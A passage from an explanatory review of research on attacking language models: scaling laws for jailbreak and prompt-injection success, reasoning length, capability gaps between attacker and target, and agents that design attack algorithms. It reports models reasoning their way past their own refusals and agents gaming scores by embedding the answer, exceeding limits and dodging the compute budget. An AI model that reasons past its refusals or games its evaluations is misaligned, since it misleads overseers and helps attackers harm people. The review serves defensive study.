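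The slopes also describe only one defence against one kind of attack. When the researchers tested the trained models on attacks not included in training, the exchange rate was even worse for the defender. However, GCG uses a lot of compute to produce training examples, and a more efficient method might give the defender more robustness for the same compute. None of the defenders used filters or monitoring. The researchers also did not adversarially train any chat models, so there is no measured slope for jailbreaks.

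### Image classifiers

Image-recognition researchers had already tried to make networks more robust by using more compute, and it helped little. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs mentioned earlier, and tested each with AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks that change the pixels slightly. The best accuracy under attack grew as training compute to the power 0.01. At that rate, ten times the compute would multiply accuracy by 1.023, for example from 70% to about 71.6%, and the electricity bill by about nine.

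*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) found that much of the compute in earlier work was wasted. By balancing model size and data better, the researchers passed the previous record with 20% less training compute, and their best network reached 74% accuracy under attack. The record was 71% in 2023, and early networks about six years before that reached 44%. Their scaling laws predict that accuracy under attack will level off at around 90%, while the best networks classify nearly 100% of unaltered images correctly. They concluded that getting far above 74% by scaling alone is impractical.

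These laws relate the defender's compute to accuracy against a fixed suite of attacks, so they have no equivalent of *s*. Like the proofs about image classifiers, they also provide little evidence about jailbreaks. But they do show that scaling can improve performance on ordinary inputs while hardly improving it on attacked ones.

### What it costs to break a chat model

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested chat models, but they varied only the attacker's compute. Each attacker had ten attempts per request. The twentyfold rise in the compute needed to reach 50% success against Qwen2.5, reported earlier, was for GCG. They also tried two attacks that use less compute: a set of ready-made ways to disguise harmful requests, and a separate language model that rewrites a request after each failure.

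| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20 trillion operations | 400 trillion | 99% falling to 73% |
| Rewriting by another model | 15.5 trillion | 38.9 trillion | 99% falling to 97% |
| Ready-made disguises | 8.2 trillion | 22.8 trillion | 99% falling to 94% |

Attackers can choose the method that needs the least compute, so breaking the larger model takes closer to 23 trillion operations than to 400 trillion. By that measure, a model with fourteen times the parameters took less than three times as much compute to break. Probably little of that increase comes from the extra compute needed to run a larger model, because each attempt also runs a judging model, which has 8 billion parameters whatever the target and uses more compute than the target does.

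The type of training made a bigger difference than size. The makers of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, released a copy after each stage of training, and Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked each copy. With the ready-made disguises, the plain language model took 9 trillion operations to break. That rose to 52 trillion after training on example answers, then fell to 41 trillion after training on people's preferences between answers and to 26 trillion after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. The attacks' success rate within ten attempts fell from 100% to 50%, then rose to 67% and 90%. The last two stages, which are meant to improve the model, removed much of the protection that training on example answers had added. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that rewards for correct answers can teach a model to put less weight on refusing.

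Extra safety training can also make a model more vulnerable to attacks it didn't cover. A version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters was trained by reinforcement learning to resist attacks written in ordinary language. The training lowered the rewriting model's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%.

None of the attacks in the study adapted to a particular defence, so the compute figures are upper limits for a skilled attacker. The figures also may not apply to the largest models, because no target had more than 8 billion parameters.

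### Longer reasoning

Developers can also use more compute when the model is in use. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it can write more of them on request. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether writing more steps makes OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models from 2024, harder to attack. They saw little hope in the alternatives, because pretraining larger models had not brought much robustness and adversarial training requires a developer to know the attacks in advance. They cite the security researcher Nicholas Carlini's view that a decade of work and more than 9,000 papers on adversarial attacks had achieved nothing.

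Longer reasoning requires no knowledge of the attack, and the team gave the models no adversarial training for these tests. Many of the tasks were arithmetic problems. The model was told to ignore a marked stretch of text, which the attacker used to try to make it give a particular wrong answer. The attack methods included long lists of misleading examples and a smaller reasoning model that learned from its failures over up to 25 attempts. For any fixed amount of attacker effort, the success rate tended towards zero as the target reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests with instructions planted in a web page. In a few cases the attacker's success rate rose at first, probably because a model that hardly reasons can't follow the attacker's instructions either.

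Results on harmful requests were mixed. Against a fixed collection of 35 known jailbreaks, robustness rose almost steadily as the target reasoned longer. But when the attacking model could reword each request freely, it succeeded within a few attempts however long the target reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. The attacker removed the obvious bad intent from a request, the target gave general information that its rules allowed, and the grading program counted this as a success because the information was relevant to the original request. This reasonably explains why reasoning didn't help, but it offers developers limited comfort, because information that the rules allow can still be useful to an attacker.

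Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They kept going until they had 20 successful attacks at each level, and the team then tried each attack on the other four levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
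| Success of attacks found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

From the lowest level to the highest, the testers' work doubled and the share of attacks that transferred roughly halved. The averages hardly differ across the middle three levels, and each level has only 20 successes, so the table supports a modest benefit but not a precise rate.

Reasoning also gives attackers a new target. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini easier to attack by making it reason less than it should, though o1-preview mostly resisted it. They also found that, at all but the lowest level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in the typical case, apparently because the model had got stuck in unproductive loops. An attacker might be able to cause such loops on purpose.

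Unlike adversarial training, longer reasoning uses extra compute on every request, including the great majority that are not attacks, although the developer can save the longest reasoning for risky requests. The team varied only the defender's reasoning in these experiments. The attacking model could make more attempts, but the team did not test what happens when it also reasons for longer, as we would expect it to when both sides use the same improved model.

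### When attackers can see or steer the reasoning

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on twelve open models, most of them with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They varied the length of the reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens by cutting it off at a limit or prompting the model to continue. One of the models, QwQ-32B, ignored planted instructions about 35% of the time with the shortest reasoning and about 75% with the longest. The rate at which it kept a secret in its instructions rose from about 60% to 80%. Refusal of harmful requests barely changed, which agrees with OpenAI's mixed results.

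Wu and colleagues then pointed out that these gains assume the attacker sees only the final answer. Many open models show their reasoning, and some commercial ones have done so too. If each token of visible reasoning has at least a small chance of containing something harmful or secret, the repeated-attempts formula applies, with each token the target generates counting as one of the attacker's attempts.

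When the team scored the reasoning instead of the answer, longer reasoning made every result worse. For one 14-billion-parameter model, the share of cases where the reasoning stayed free of the planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%, and its rate of keeping the secret fell by roughly 60%. The models' scores on harmful requests fell by 20% to 40%.

The first of those figures makes the problem look worse than it is. Someone who plants instructions in a document usually wants to change what the model does, and, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, a model may discuss planted instructions in its reasoning and then rightly ignore them. But an attacker who wants a secret, or instructions for causing harm, has it as soon as the model writes it anywhere, including in its reasoning.

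Hiding the reasoning helps but does not remove the problem. In a public contest run by Gray Swan, participants got both o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their hidden reasoning at least ten times, in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Models also increasingly use tools, such as search engines, while they reason, so an attacker can cause harm before the model gives a final answer. Wu and colleagues simulated this with models that had no real tools. One model's resistance to planted instructions fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens. The drop is small and the test was artificial, but the trend is the opposite of what OpenAI found for final answers.

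*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) hypothesizes that extra reasoning improves robustness more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. In its experiments, the same extra reasoning added more robustness to models that were already robust, and differences in model size did not explain this. If the hypothesis is right, reasoning can't make up for weak training, but adversarial training makes reasoning more effective. Training and reasoning would then multiply each other's effect, and the exchange rate that Howe and colleagues measured for training alone would understate what a defender can gain from using both.

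### Models that reason their way past a refusal

Training a model to reason can also make it comply with more harmful requests, even when they contain no disguise or trick. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) examined open models trained to reason on harmless material such as mathematics and code. This training raised the models' compliance with the plainly harmful requests in StrongREJECT from under 5% to between 60% and 95%. The effect appeared in models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and in one series a thousand training examples were enough to cause it.

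In 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, the model had reasoned its way into helping. For instance, it might assume that a person asking how to steal card details was a security professional testing a shop's defences, although nothing in the request suggested this. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. It differs from the self-attack success defined earlier because no attacker is involved, but the excuses resemble those that human attackers write, and Yong and Bach found that they can also jailbreak other models.

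The models could still recognise harm. They labelled the same requests as safe or unsafe with 95% to 99% accuracy. To see what the excuses did, Yong and Bach measured two patterns in one model's internal activity, one linked to compliance and the other to how harmful a request seems. On average, a sentence with an excuse raised the compliance score by 3.1 and lowered the harmfulness score by 2.9. When they had the model rewrite that sentence without the excuse, leaving everything before it unchanged, neither score moved by more than 0.2. Artificially strengthening the harmfulness pattern after an excuse brought refusals back.

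In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that models likewise recognised harm and then overrode that judgement in nearly 80% of the unsafe answers analysed. For DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese reasoning model, the share was 93.7%. Their count is higher than Yong and Bach's partly because they used a broader definition. In more than half of their cases, the model did not invent an innocent purpose but decided that a warning would make a harmful answer acceptable.

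These findings seem to contradict OpenAI's, where more reasoning lowered attack success. The most likely explanation is that the models were trained differently. OpenAI's models had learned its safety policies and showed the clearest gains on tasks with unambiguous rules, while Yong and Bach's models had learned to reason from data with no safety examples. A model that has learned only to reach an answer will tend to reason its way past a refusal, as it would past any other obstacle.

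If so, the problem should be easy to fix, and it was in both studies. Yong and Bach added 50 examples of careful reasoning about harmful requests to the training data of a model with 7 billion parameters. The model then refused more than 95% of such requests and lost none of its ability in mathematics and science. About 37% of its safe responses still contained excuses, but the model no longer acted on them. Mao and colleagues retrained Qwen3-32B on corrected versions of its own faulty reasoning. Its average attack success rate across five safety tests fell from 39.8% to 6.1%, while its average score on four reasoning tests fell only from 85.8 to 84.9.

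## Experiments that set models of different capability against one another

In the compute experiments, an attacker could work longer but not become more skilled. To find out how much skill helps an attacker, researchers have many models attack many others under the same rules. The results fill in a table like the invented one with models A, B and C.

### More than 600 pairings

Panfilov and colleagues tested jailbreaks with 22 attackers and 29 targets, which gave 638 possible pairings. The attackers were open models that the researchers had trained not to refuse, and the targets included both open and closed models. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

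The attackers used four methods modelled on human red-teaming, which depend heavily on skill with language. In PAIR, for example, the attacking model reads the target's reply and rewrites its prompt. In Crescendo, it starts with harmless conversation and works towards the request over several turns.

*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* measured each model's general capability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in 14 subjects, including law, physics and psychology. An attacker's average success rose with this score, roughly in a straight line. Targets became less vulnerable once their score passed that of the strongest attacker, a drop the paper describes as sharp.

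Four early Llama models from Meta resisted attack much better than their capability scores would predict, probably because of heavy safety training. This makes the drop in attack success against the most capable targets harder to interpret. Those targets were closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which have also put a lot of work into safety training. If Meta could make a weak model hard to break, some of the closed models' robustness may also come from training rather than capability.

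Attack success was also closely linked to scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro. Panfilov and colleagues concluded that developers should measure how persuasive and manipulative their models are, since these abilities may make a model a better attacker. This is plausible because these attacks rely largely on persuading the target. But models that do well in psychology mostly do well in physics too, and with only 22 attackers it is hard to tell which subject matters.

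### The capability-gap curve

Ten percentage points mean more near the top of a test than in the middle. A model that goes from 50% to 60% has removed a fifth of its errors, while one that goes from 89% to 99% has removed ten elevenths of them. The researchers therefore converted scores to logits, which stretch the scale near its ends:

logit(*x*) = log(*x*/(1 − *x*))

With this scale, the first improvement is worth 0.41 and the second 2.50. The capability gap is then

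gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

For each target, they fitted a line that predicts attack success from the gap. The median fit was

logit(ASR) = 1.73 · gap − 0.79

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, so each extra unit of gap multiplies those odds by e^1.73, or about 5.6. For an attacker that scores 0.62 and a target that scores 0.80, the logits are 0.49 and 1.39, and the gap is −0.90. The right side is then −2.34, so the odds of success are about one to ten.

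| Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap | Predicted attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.80 | −0.90 | 9% |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.80 | 0.62 | +0.90 | 68% |

The curve also predicts that a model becomes easier to attack if it stays in use while attackers improve. Suppose a company releases a model that scores 0.80 and never updates it. If the best attacker available to outsiders scores 0.62, they succeed on 9% of requests. The rate rises to 31% when someone publishes an open model that scores 0.80, and to 65% when one that scores 0.90 comes out. Panfilov and colleagues therefore warn that stronger open models increase the risk to existing systems.

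The same curve cannot show whether attack and defence keep level as models become more capable, because its equation contains only the difference between the two models' scores. The prediction therefore stays the same whenever both scores rise by the same number of logits, whatever the data look like. Two models of equal capability have a gap of zero, so the prediction is 31% whether both score 0.30 or both score 0.90.

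An equation that left the matter open would give each side its own slope:

logit(ASR) = *a* · logit(attacker's score) − *d* · logit(target's score) + *b*

When a model attacks itself, the two scores are equal and the right side becomes (*a* − *d*) · logit(score) + *b*. Self-attack success rises with capability if *a* is larger than *d* and falls if *a* is smaller. A curve that depends only on the capability gap assumes that *a* and *d* are equal.

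The individual fits don't test this assumption either. Each one covers a single target, so the gap changes only when the attacker does, and the slope of 1.73 estimates *a* but contains no information about *d*. To learn about *d*, we have to compare the heights of the lines for different targets.

### Success at equal capability

The height of a target's line at a gap of zero is the predicted success of an attacker exactly as capable as the target, which is self-attack success as defined earlier. If *a* equals *d*, this height should be the same for weak and strong targets. In Panfilov and colleagues' fits, it is greater for the more capable models in both families below.

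| Target | Height of the line at zero gap | Attack success at equal capability |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 1.31 | 79% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 2.83 | 94% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | −1.50 | 18% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 1.23 | 77% |

So among these open models, attack improved more than defence, which the median curve can't show. Three of the four rates are also far above the curve's 31%, so it is a poor predictor for any particular target.

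The heights come only from PAIR, Crescendo and plain requests with no attack method. Very small models may also make the rise look steeper than it is. A model with half a billion parameters might agree to help but write an answer too garbled for the judging program to count as harmful, which would lower the success rate even though the target didn't resist the attack. The Llama comparison is weaker still because its two models come from different releases, and Meta may have trained them differently.

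The model's developer mattered about as much as its size. The two small models, which come from different companies, differ by 61 percentage points, slightly more than the two Llama models of different sizes do.

The heights for closed models are extrapolated, because none of the 22 attackers was as capable as those models. The evidence that attack improves faster than resistance therefore does not extend to the strongest models, whose developers most need it.

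### Strong models attacking their peers

Kritz and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, used strong closed models as attackers. They could not retrain these models to remove their refusals, so a person first jailbroke each one until it would attack other models or itself. The jailbroken model then tried a range of red-teaming strategies and learned from its failures. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro were the best attackers, succeeding on 93% and 91% of HarmBench requests respectively against OpenAI's GPT-4o, with similar results against other capable models.

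These three models were roughly equal in capability, so the median curve would have predicted about 31%. The attackers probably did so much better because a person helped them at the start and they had a choice of strategies. GPT-4o may also have been easier to break than the median target. The 31% itself depends on the methods and the number of attempts that Panfilov and colleagues allowed.

The experiment also shows that a released model's refusal to do red-teaming offers little protection, because a person who gets past it once can then use the model to red-team as many targets as they like.

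In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) had four reasoning models attack nine target models through conversation. The attackers, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B, received written instructions and then worked with no further human involvement. The test set had 70 harmful requests. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports an overall success rate of 97.14%.

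That number equals 68 out of 70, so it most likely counts the requests that at least one of the 36 attacker-target pairings got answered. It can't be an average over all conversations, because the targets differed widely and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet resisted far better than the rest. If so, someone who doesn't care which model answers can get almost anything on the list, but the number is little help in estimating how often a given attacker breaks a given target.

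The survey describes the result as an "alignment regression", in which more capable reasoning models become better at undermining other models' safeguards. The experiment supports this only weakly, because its four attackers come from four companies and differ in training and willingness to attack as well as in capability. Four attackers are too few to separate these causes.

We also can't compare the 31%, the 93% and the 97% to find a trend, because the studies used different methods, judges and budgets. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reproduced 30 published attacks and ran them all under one set of rules. Success against the same model ranged from 0% to 94% depending on the attack. Trying many independent variants worked better against some targets, while refining one attack using the target's replies worked better against others. A ranking of models by how well they attack or resist may therefore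 change with the method.

The methods that Panfilov and colleagues studied still sometimes work on newer models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tests Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8. The most successful method was a tree search, in which the attacker develops several versions of a prompt and keeps the promising ones. It worked in 5.0% to 8.8% of attempts, depending on the target. Methods that refine a single prompt came next, then persuasion, then fixed templates, although persuasion did almost as well as the tree search against Fable 5.1.

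An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judges found the reply harmful. Each rate is the share of attempts that succeeded, so a request that the team attacked in several ways counts several times. These rates are not comparable with Panfilov and colleagues' ASR@25.

### Four Gemini models against one another

A newer table, in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), includes a strong closed model attacking itself. The researchers had four of Google's Gemini models attack one another and themselves with prompt injection, not jailbreaks. They work at Google DeepMind, so they could run the models without safety classifiers or any other protection outside the model.

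The researchers wrote 100 scenarios with Gemini's help. In each, the target uses software tools to do a task for a user, such as booking a tutoring session, and the attacker controls some of the text in the last tool result. The attack succeeds if the target's next step is to use an unrelated tool in a particular way, such as entering specified readings in a health log. The planted actions are harmless by design, because the researchers wanted to test whether a model follows instructions from the wrong source, separately from whether it recognises danger.

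The attacker is a group of sixteen copies of one model, in eight teams of two. Each copy can test up to 20 attacks on the target, for a total of up to 320 per scenario. The copies can look at the best attacks so far and exchange notes with one another. Each team starts with a strategy from a library that the researchers had built in runs on an older Gemini model. Kurakin and colleagues report the share of scenarios in which the target resisted, and the table below converts this into the share in which an attack succeeded within the first 150 tests.

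| Attacker (rows) / target (columns) | 3.6 Flash | 3.7 Flash | 3.8 Flash | 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | **83%** | 21% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 87% | **18%** | 23% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89% | 30% | **27%** | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97% | 69% | 66% | **13%** |

Self-attack success is far from constant here. It falls from 83% for the oldest model to 13% for the newest, so over the whole series defence gained more than attack. The formula from the first section splits each step into the two gains, in percentage points:

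| Step | Gain in attack | Gain in defence | Change in self-attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 Flash to 3.7 Flash | 4 | 69 | −65 |
| 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 12 | 3 | +9 |
| 3.8 Flash to 4 Argon | 39 | 53 | −14 |

Nearly all of the fall comes with the step to 3.7 Flash, and general capability probably had little to do with it. As attackers, 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash are almost indistinguishable against all four targets, whereas a much more capable model should also have been better at attacking. The more likely cause is that Google trained 3.7 Flash specifically to resist prompt injection.

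The step to 4 Argon looks more like a change in capability, since the gains in attack and resistance are both large. Argon breaks 3.8 Flash in 66% of scenarios, while 3.8 Flash breaks itself in 27%. Within 150 tests, none of the three Flash models broke Argon in any scenario, but Argon broke itself in 13. Testing Argon only with the previous generation of attackers would have missed these failures.

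As in the invented table, the gain from using a newer attacker depends on the target. Against 3.8 Flash, replacing the older attacker with Argon adds 39 points. Against Argon, it adds only 13, because the older attacker scores zero and the score can't go any lower, however far that attacker is from succeeding.

The 9-point rise from 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash may be due to chance, since with 100 scenarios each rate has a standard error of about 4 points. The paper also reports results for 3.8 Flash against 3.6 Flash in two comparisons, with success rates of 89% and 83%.

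Kurakin and colleagues also attacked three open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Even the weakest Gemini attacker succeeded against each of them in more than 90% of scenarios. All three do well on standard capability tests, so a capable model isn't necessarily robust, and differences between developers' safeguards can matter more than differences in capability.

### How the set-up changes the score

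Argon broke itself in 13% of scenarios within 150 tests and in 34% within all 320. If the scenarios were equally hard and the tests independent, 13% within 150 tests would imply only 26% within 320. When Hughes and colleagues sent random variations of a request, success grew more slowly than this calculation predicts. Here it grew at least as fast, presumably because the attacking copies learn from earlier tests and improve their later attacks. Argon was still by far the hardest target to break. With all 320 tests, Argon broke the three Flash models in 90% to 99% of scenarios.

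The library of strategies matters as well. These are the results for 3.8 Flash attacking itself within 150 tests:

| What the attacker has | Attack success |
|---|---|
| An empty library that stays empty | 9% |
| The ready-made library | 27% |
| An empty library that grows after each success | 39% |
| The ready-made library and a view of the target's reasoning | 39% |

Self-attack success varies more than fourfold even though the attacker and target stay the same. That is a bigger change than the one between 3.8 Flash and Argon under fixed conditions. A developer that improves its testing tools between models could easily mistake the effect of better tools for a change in the models.

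Argon used the library differently. Against 3.8 Flash, it succeeded in 65% of scenarios with an empty library and 66% with the ready-made one, so other attackers' ideas hardly helped it. Its success rate was 95% when the library grew with its own successes. The main table used the ready-made library, so Argon might also break itself more than 13% of the time if it could build on its successes.

The researchers found that Argon's copies checked the shared results more often than weaker attackers did and gathered around promising ideas sooner. They were also better at making the planted action look like a necessary part of the user's task and at choosing wording that didn't make the target suspicious. This agrees with Panfilov and colleagues' finding about social-science scores, at least in that both point to an ability to anticipate how the target will read a text.

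Kurakin and colleagues suggest that attack skill can also be measured by how well a model finds and exploits software flaws. They compared five attackers using ExploitBench, which tests this ability.

| Attacker | ExploitBench score | Success against 3.6 Flash | Success against 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22% | 83% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 25% | 85% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 91% | 3% |
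| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 89% | 3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 97% | 13% |

The best attacker has the highest score and the two worst have the lowest scores, but GLM-5.3 attacked no better than Kimi K3 despite a much higher score. With only five models, a link between score and attacking ability is little more than a reasonable guess.

Because the planted actions are harmless, these rates don't carry over directly to attacks that steal data or money. The team ran a separate comparison on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, an older benchmark in which the attacker's aim is openly malicious. GLM-5.3 attacked 3.6 Flash with Google's outer defences switched on and succeeded in 6 of the 80 scenarios within 25 tests, while an existing automated attack succeeded in 2. The defences, the malicious aims and the smaller budget may all have lowered the rate, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

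### Are human attackers falling behind?

Panfilov and colleagues inferred from their curve that attackers whose capability stays fixed, such as people, may become ineffective as models improve. An attacker equivalent to a score of 0.80 would succeed on 31% of requests against a target that also scores 0.80, but on only 10% against one that scores 0.90 and 3% against one that scores 0.95.

The curve is hard to apply to human attackers because nobody knows what MMLU-Pro score to give a person. The test covers 14 subjects, and few people could answer advanced questions in more than a handful of them. If a skilled jailbreaker would score 0.40, the curve predicts success on about 1% of requests against a model that scores 0.85, so human red-teaming of strong models should already have been nearly hopeless. Yet Kurakin and colleagues note that human attackers in a public contest run by Gray Swan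 consistently got prompt injections past the defences of leading models. The contestants could make far more than 25 attempts, but a person can also clearly be good at deceiving a model without knowing much chemistry or law.

The same objection applies to models, because the forecast uses one benchmark score to represent both attack skill and resistance, which can differ. The survey that reported the 97.14% also mentions attackers with only a billion parameters that, after reinforcement learning, broke much larger models. From 3.6 Flash to 3.7 Flash, resistance improved greatly while attack skill barely changed. Benchmarks also measure differences in ability poorly near the top of the scale. The logit grows without limit as a score approaches 100%, so for two models above 95%, a few wrongly marked questions could change the gap more than a real difference in ability does.

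Still, recent evidence partly fits the forecast. OpenAI's forty testers needed twice as much effort against o1-preview when it reasoned at its highest level. By autumn 2026, according to Kurakin and colleagues, attacks from the Gray Swan contest worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude, but automated attackers still succeeded in the researchers' own tests.

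However, the figure of less than 1% is for fixed attacks, in the first section's sense, which people had written earlier and testers reused on the new models. These old human attacks have stopped working, as we would expect if developers train on them, but a person who studied the new model and adapted to it might do better. The automated attackers could adapt to each target, so the comparison favours them. They were also trying to get harmless actions, which a target has less reason to refuse than the malicious ones contestants sought.

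People can also work with a model. In Kritz and colleagues' experiment, a person supplied the initial jailbreak and a strong model carried out the rest of the attack, so the pair's capability rose with the model's. The ready-made library tripled 3.8 Flash's success against itself, which suggests that a person with good ideas can help a mediocre attacker a lot, though a strong one less.

Such a person's success then depends on which models they can use. The three open attackers, which anyone can download and strip of refusals, broke Argon in at most 3% of scenarios. Argon broke itself in 13%, but an outsider would have to get past its refusals and Google's monitoring to use it as an attacker.

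## AI agents that design new attack algorithms

The Gemini attackers in the previous section wrote each attack themselves. An AI agent, a language model that can run code and work through many steps unaided, can also write a program that searches for attacks, and then improve it. GCG, from the compute experiments, is one such program, designed by human researchers. It searches for a string that makes the target more likely to give the reply the attacker wants, instead of using persuasion.

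A better program that searches for attacks is useful against any model whose internals the attacker can see, whereas a persuasive prompt may work only for one request or one model.

### Claudini

*Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026), whose first author also led the capability-gap study, set agents to work on such programs. They started with a library of 33 attack methods that people had published since 2019, and repeated four steps:

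1. Read the code and scores of the existing methods.
2. Propose a new search method and write it as code.
3. Run it with a fixed amount of computation.
4. Study the score and decide what to try next.

Each new method went into the library, so later attempts could build on it. The loop is based on "autoresearch", which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026 to let an agent improve the code that trains a small model. *AutoRISE* (2026) applies the same idea to programs that generate jailbreaks in ordinary language, and keeps or reverses each change according to its score.

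In *Claudini*, the score is a loss built from the terms −log *p*(*t*), where *p*(*t*) is the probability the target assigns to each token *t* of the desired reply. A loss of zero means the target is certain to produce that reply.

The researchers first had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 attack GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that labels messages as safe or unsafe and can serve as a filter for another model. The agent developed its methods on a single harmful query, with 10^15 operations per trial. The researchers then tested these methods on 40 other queries about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with 3 × 10^17 operations per attack. The best human-designed method got 48% of these queries past the filter. Two independent runs of the agent produced methods that got 75% and 80% past it.

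That is 19 of the 40 queries against 30 and 32, a gap too large to attribute to chance. But in each run, the researchers picked the algorithm version that succeeded most often on these same 40 queries from a hundred versions, which somewhat inflates the agent's results. An earlier version of *Claudini* reported 40% for the agent and at most 10% for existing methods. The existing methods also score higher in the later paper, so the test conditions must have changed, and the agent's lead has shrunk from fourfold to less than twofold.

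### Transfer to other models

An attack method might do well only because it exploits a quirk of one target. To rule this out, the researchers had Opus develop methods for forcing a model to output ten random tokens, a task with no meaning. The agent ran 100 experiments on three open models in turn, with 10^17 operations per attack. The researchers also tuned the settings of 25 human-designed methods with Optuna, a standard automatic tool, giving each method 100 trials. The agent had beaten the best of these tuned methods by its sixth experiment.

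The table compares the agent's 82nd version with the best earlier method for each model, tuned or untuned, on random targets that the agent had not seen.

| Target | Used in development? | Loss, best earlier method | Loss, agent's version 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Yes | 2.24 | **0.27** |
| Llama 2 7B | Yes | **3.05** | 4.49 |
| Gemma 7B | Yes | 2.44 | **2.33** |
| Gemma 2 2B | No | **0.27** | 1.41 |
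| Llama 3 8B | No | 2.01 | **0.77** |

The agent's method has a lower loss than the best earlier method on three of the five models. This comparison favors the earlier methods, because the best of dozens is chosen separately for each model. Averaged over all five models, the agent's method, version 82, has a loss of 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best single earlier method. But an attacker who used only the agent's method would do worse against Llama 2 and Gemma 2 than one who also tried the earlier methods.

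The researchers then used the same methods for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text. In each of 50 cases, the attacker had to make the model output a fixed word instead of following the user's instruction. On the 70-billion-parameter version, the best methods from Opus and from Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, succeeded every time, while the best tuned human-designed method succeeded 82% of the time. On the 8-billion-parameter version, with a tenth of the computation per attack, Kimi's method reached 92% and Opus's 84%.

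The agents had never worked on Meta-SecAlign or on prompt injection, so this is good evidence that they had found better search methods in general. It is weaker evidence of how much safety the target lost, because the target was already unsafe, since old methods broke it 82% of the time, and because getting a model to output one word is easier than getting it to carry out a harmful action.

None of these experiments measures how well a model attacks itself, because the agents attacked other models, most of them much smaller. The methods also require access to the target's internals, so only the developer can run them directly on a closed model.

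### Recombination more than invention

Most of the progress came from merging published methods and adjusting their settings. Version 82 combines variants of one earlier method with a technique from another, and is the best of 46 versions that differ only in their settings. The few new ideas were mostly ways to handle a stuck search, such as changing some tokens at random after a long stretch without improvement. Opus and Kimi independently produced the same central idea.

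To test how much the agents relied on the library, the researchers removed it, leaving them only GCG and internet access. On Qwen2.5 7B, Opus's lowest loss in development rose from 0.12 to 2.12, and the lowest loss for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rose from 1.06 to 6.03. Although Opus found one of the missing methods online, it did worse without the library than Optuna, a tool that can only adjust settings, which had reached 1.41 using the library's human-designed methods.

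These agents were therefore good at exploiting published ideas, but there is little sign that they could have replaced the researchers who published them. *Claudini* treats its results as a lower bound, partly because the agents had to run a complete attack to test each idea, whereas a human researcher can test part of an idea and examine what went wrong. Recombining old attacks is still a problem for defenders, because every published attack gives the next agent more material, and old attacks evidently had a lot of unused potential.

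The agents also found ways to improve their scores without improving their attacks. GPT-5.5 found within eight attempts that the attack text was long enough to contain the wanted reply. Including the reply gave the lowest loss of any method in the comparison on new random targets, 0.04, but did worse than the tuned human-designed methods against Meta-SecAlign. After about 95 versions, Opus began to exceed the length limit and to reuse earlier results to get around the computation budget. These tricks lowered the loss in development but did not help on new queries, so checking whether an attack has improved requires testing it on material the agent has not seen.

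Kimi's lowest loss on new targets was 0.24, about the same as Opus's 0.26. GPT-5.5 reached 2.10 without the shortcut. GLM-5.1, another open Chinese model, reached 3.64, worse than the tuned human-designed method's 2.45. The agents ran in different software, so these results are weak evidence about which model designs attacks best. They do show that an attacker can do this work with a model that anyone can download.

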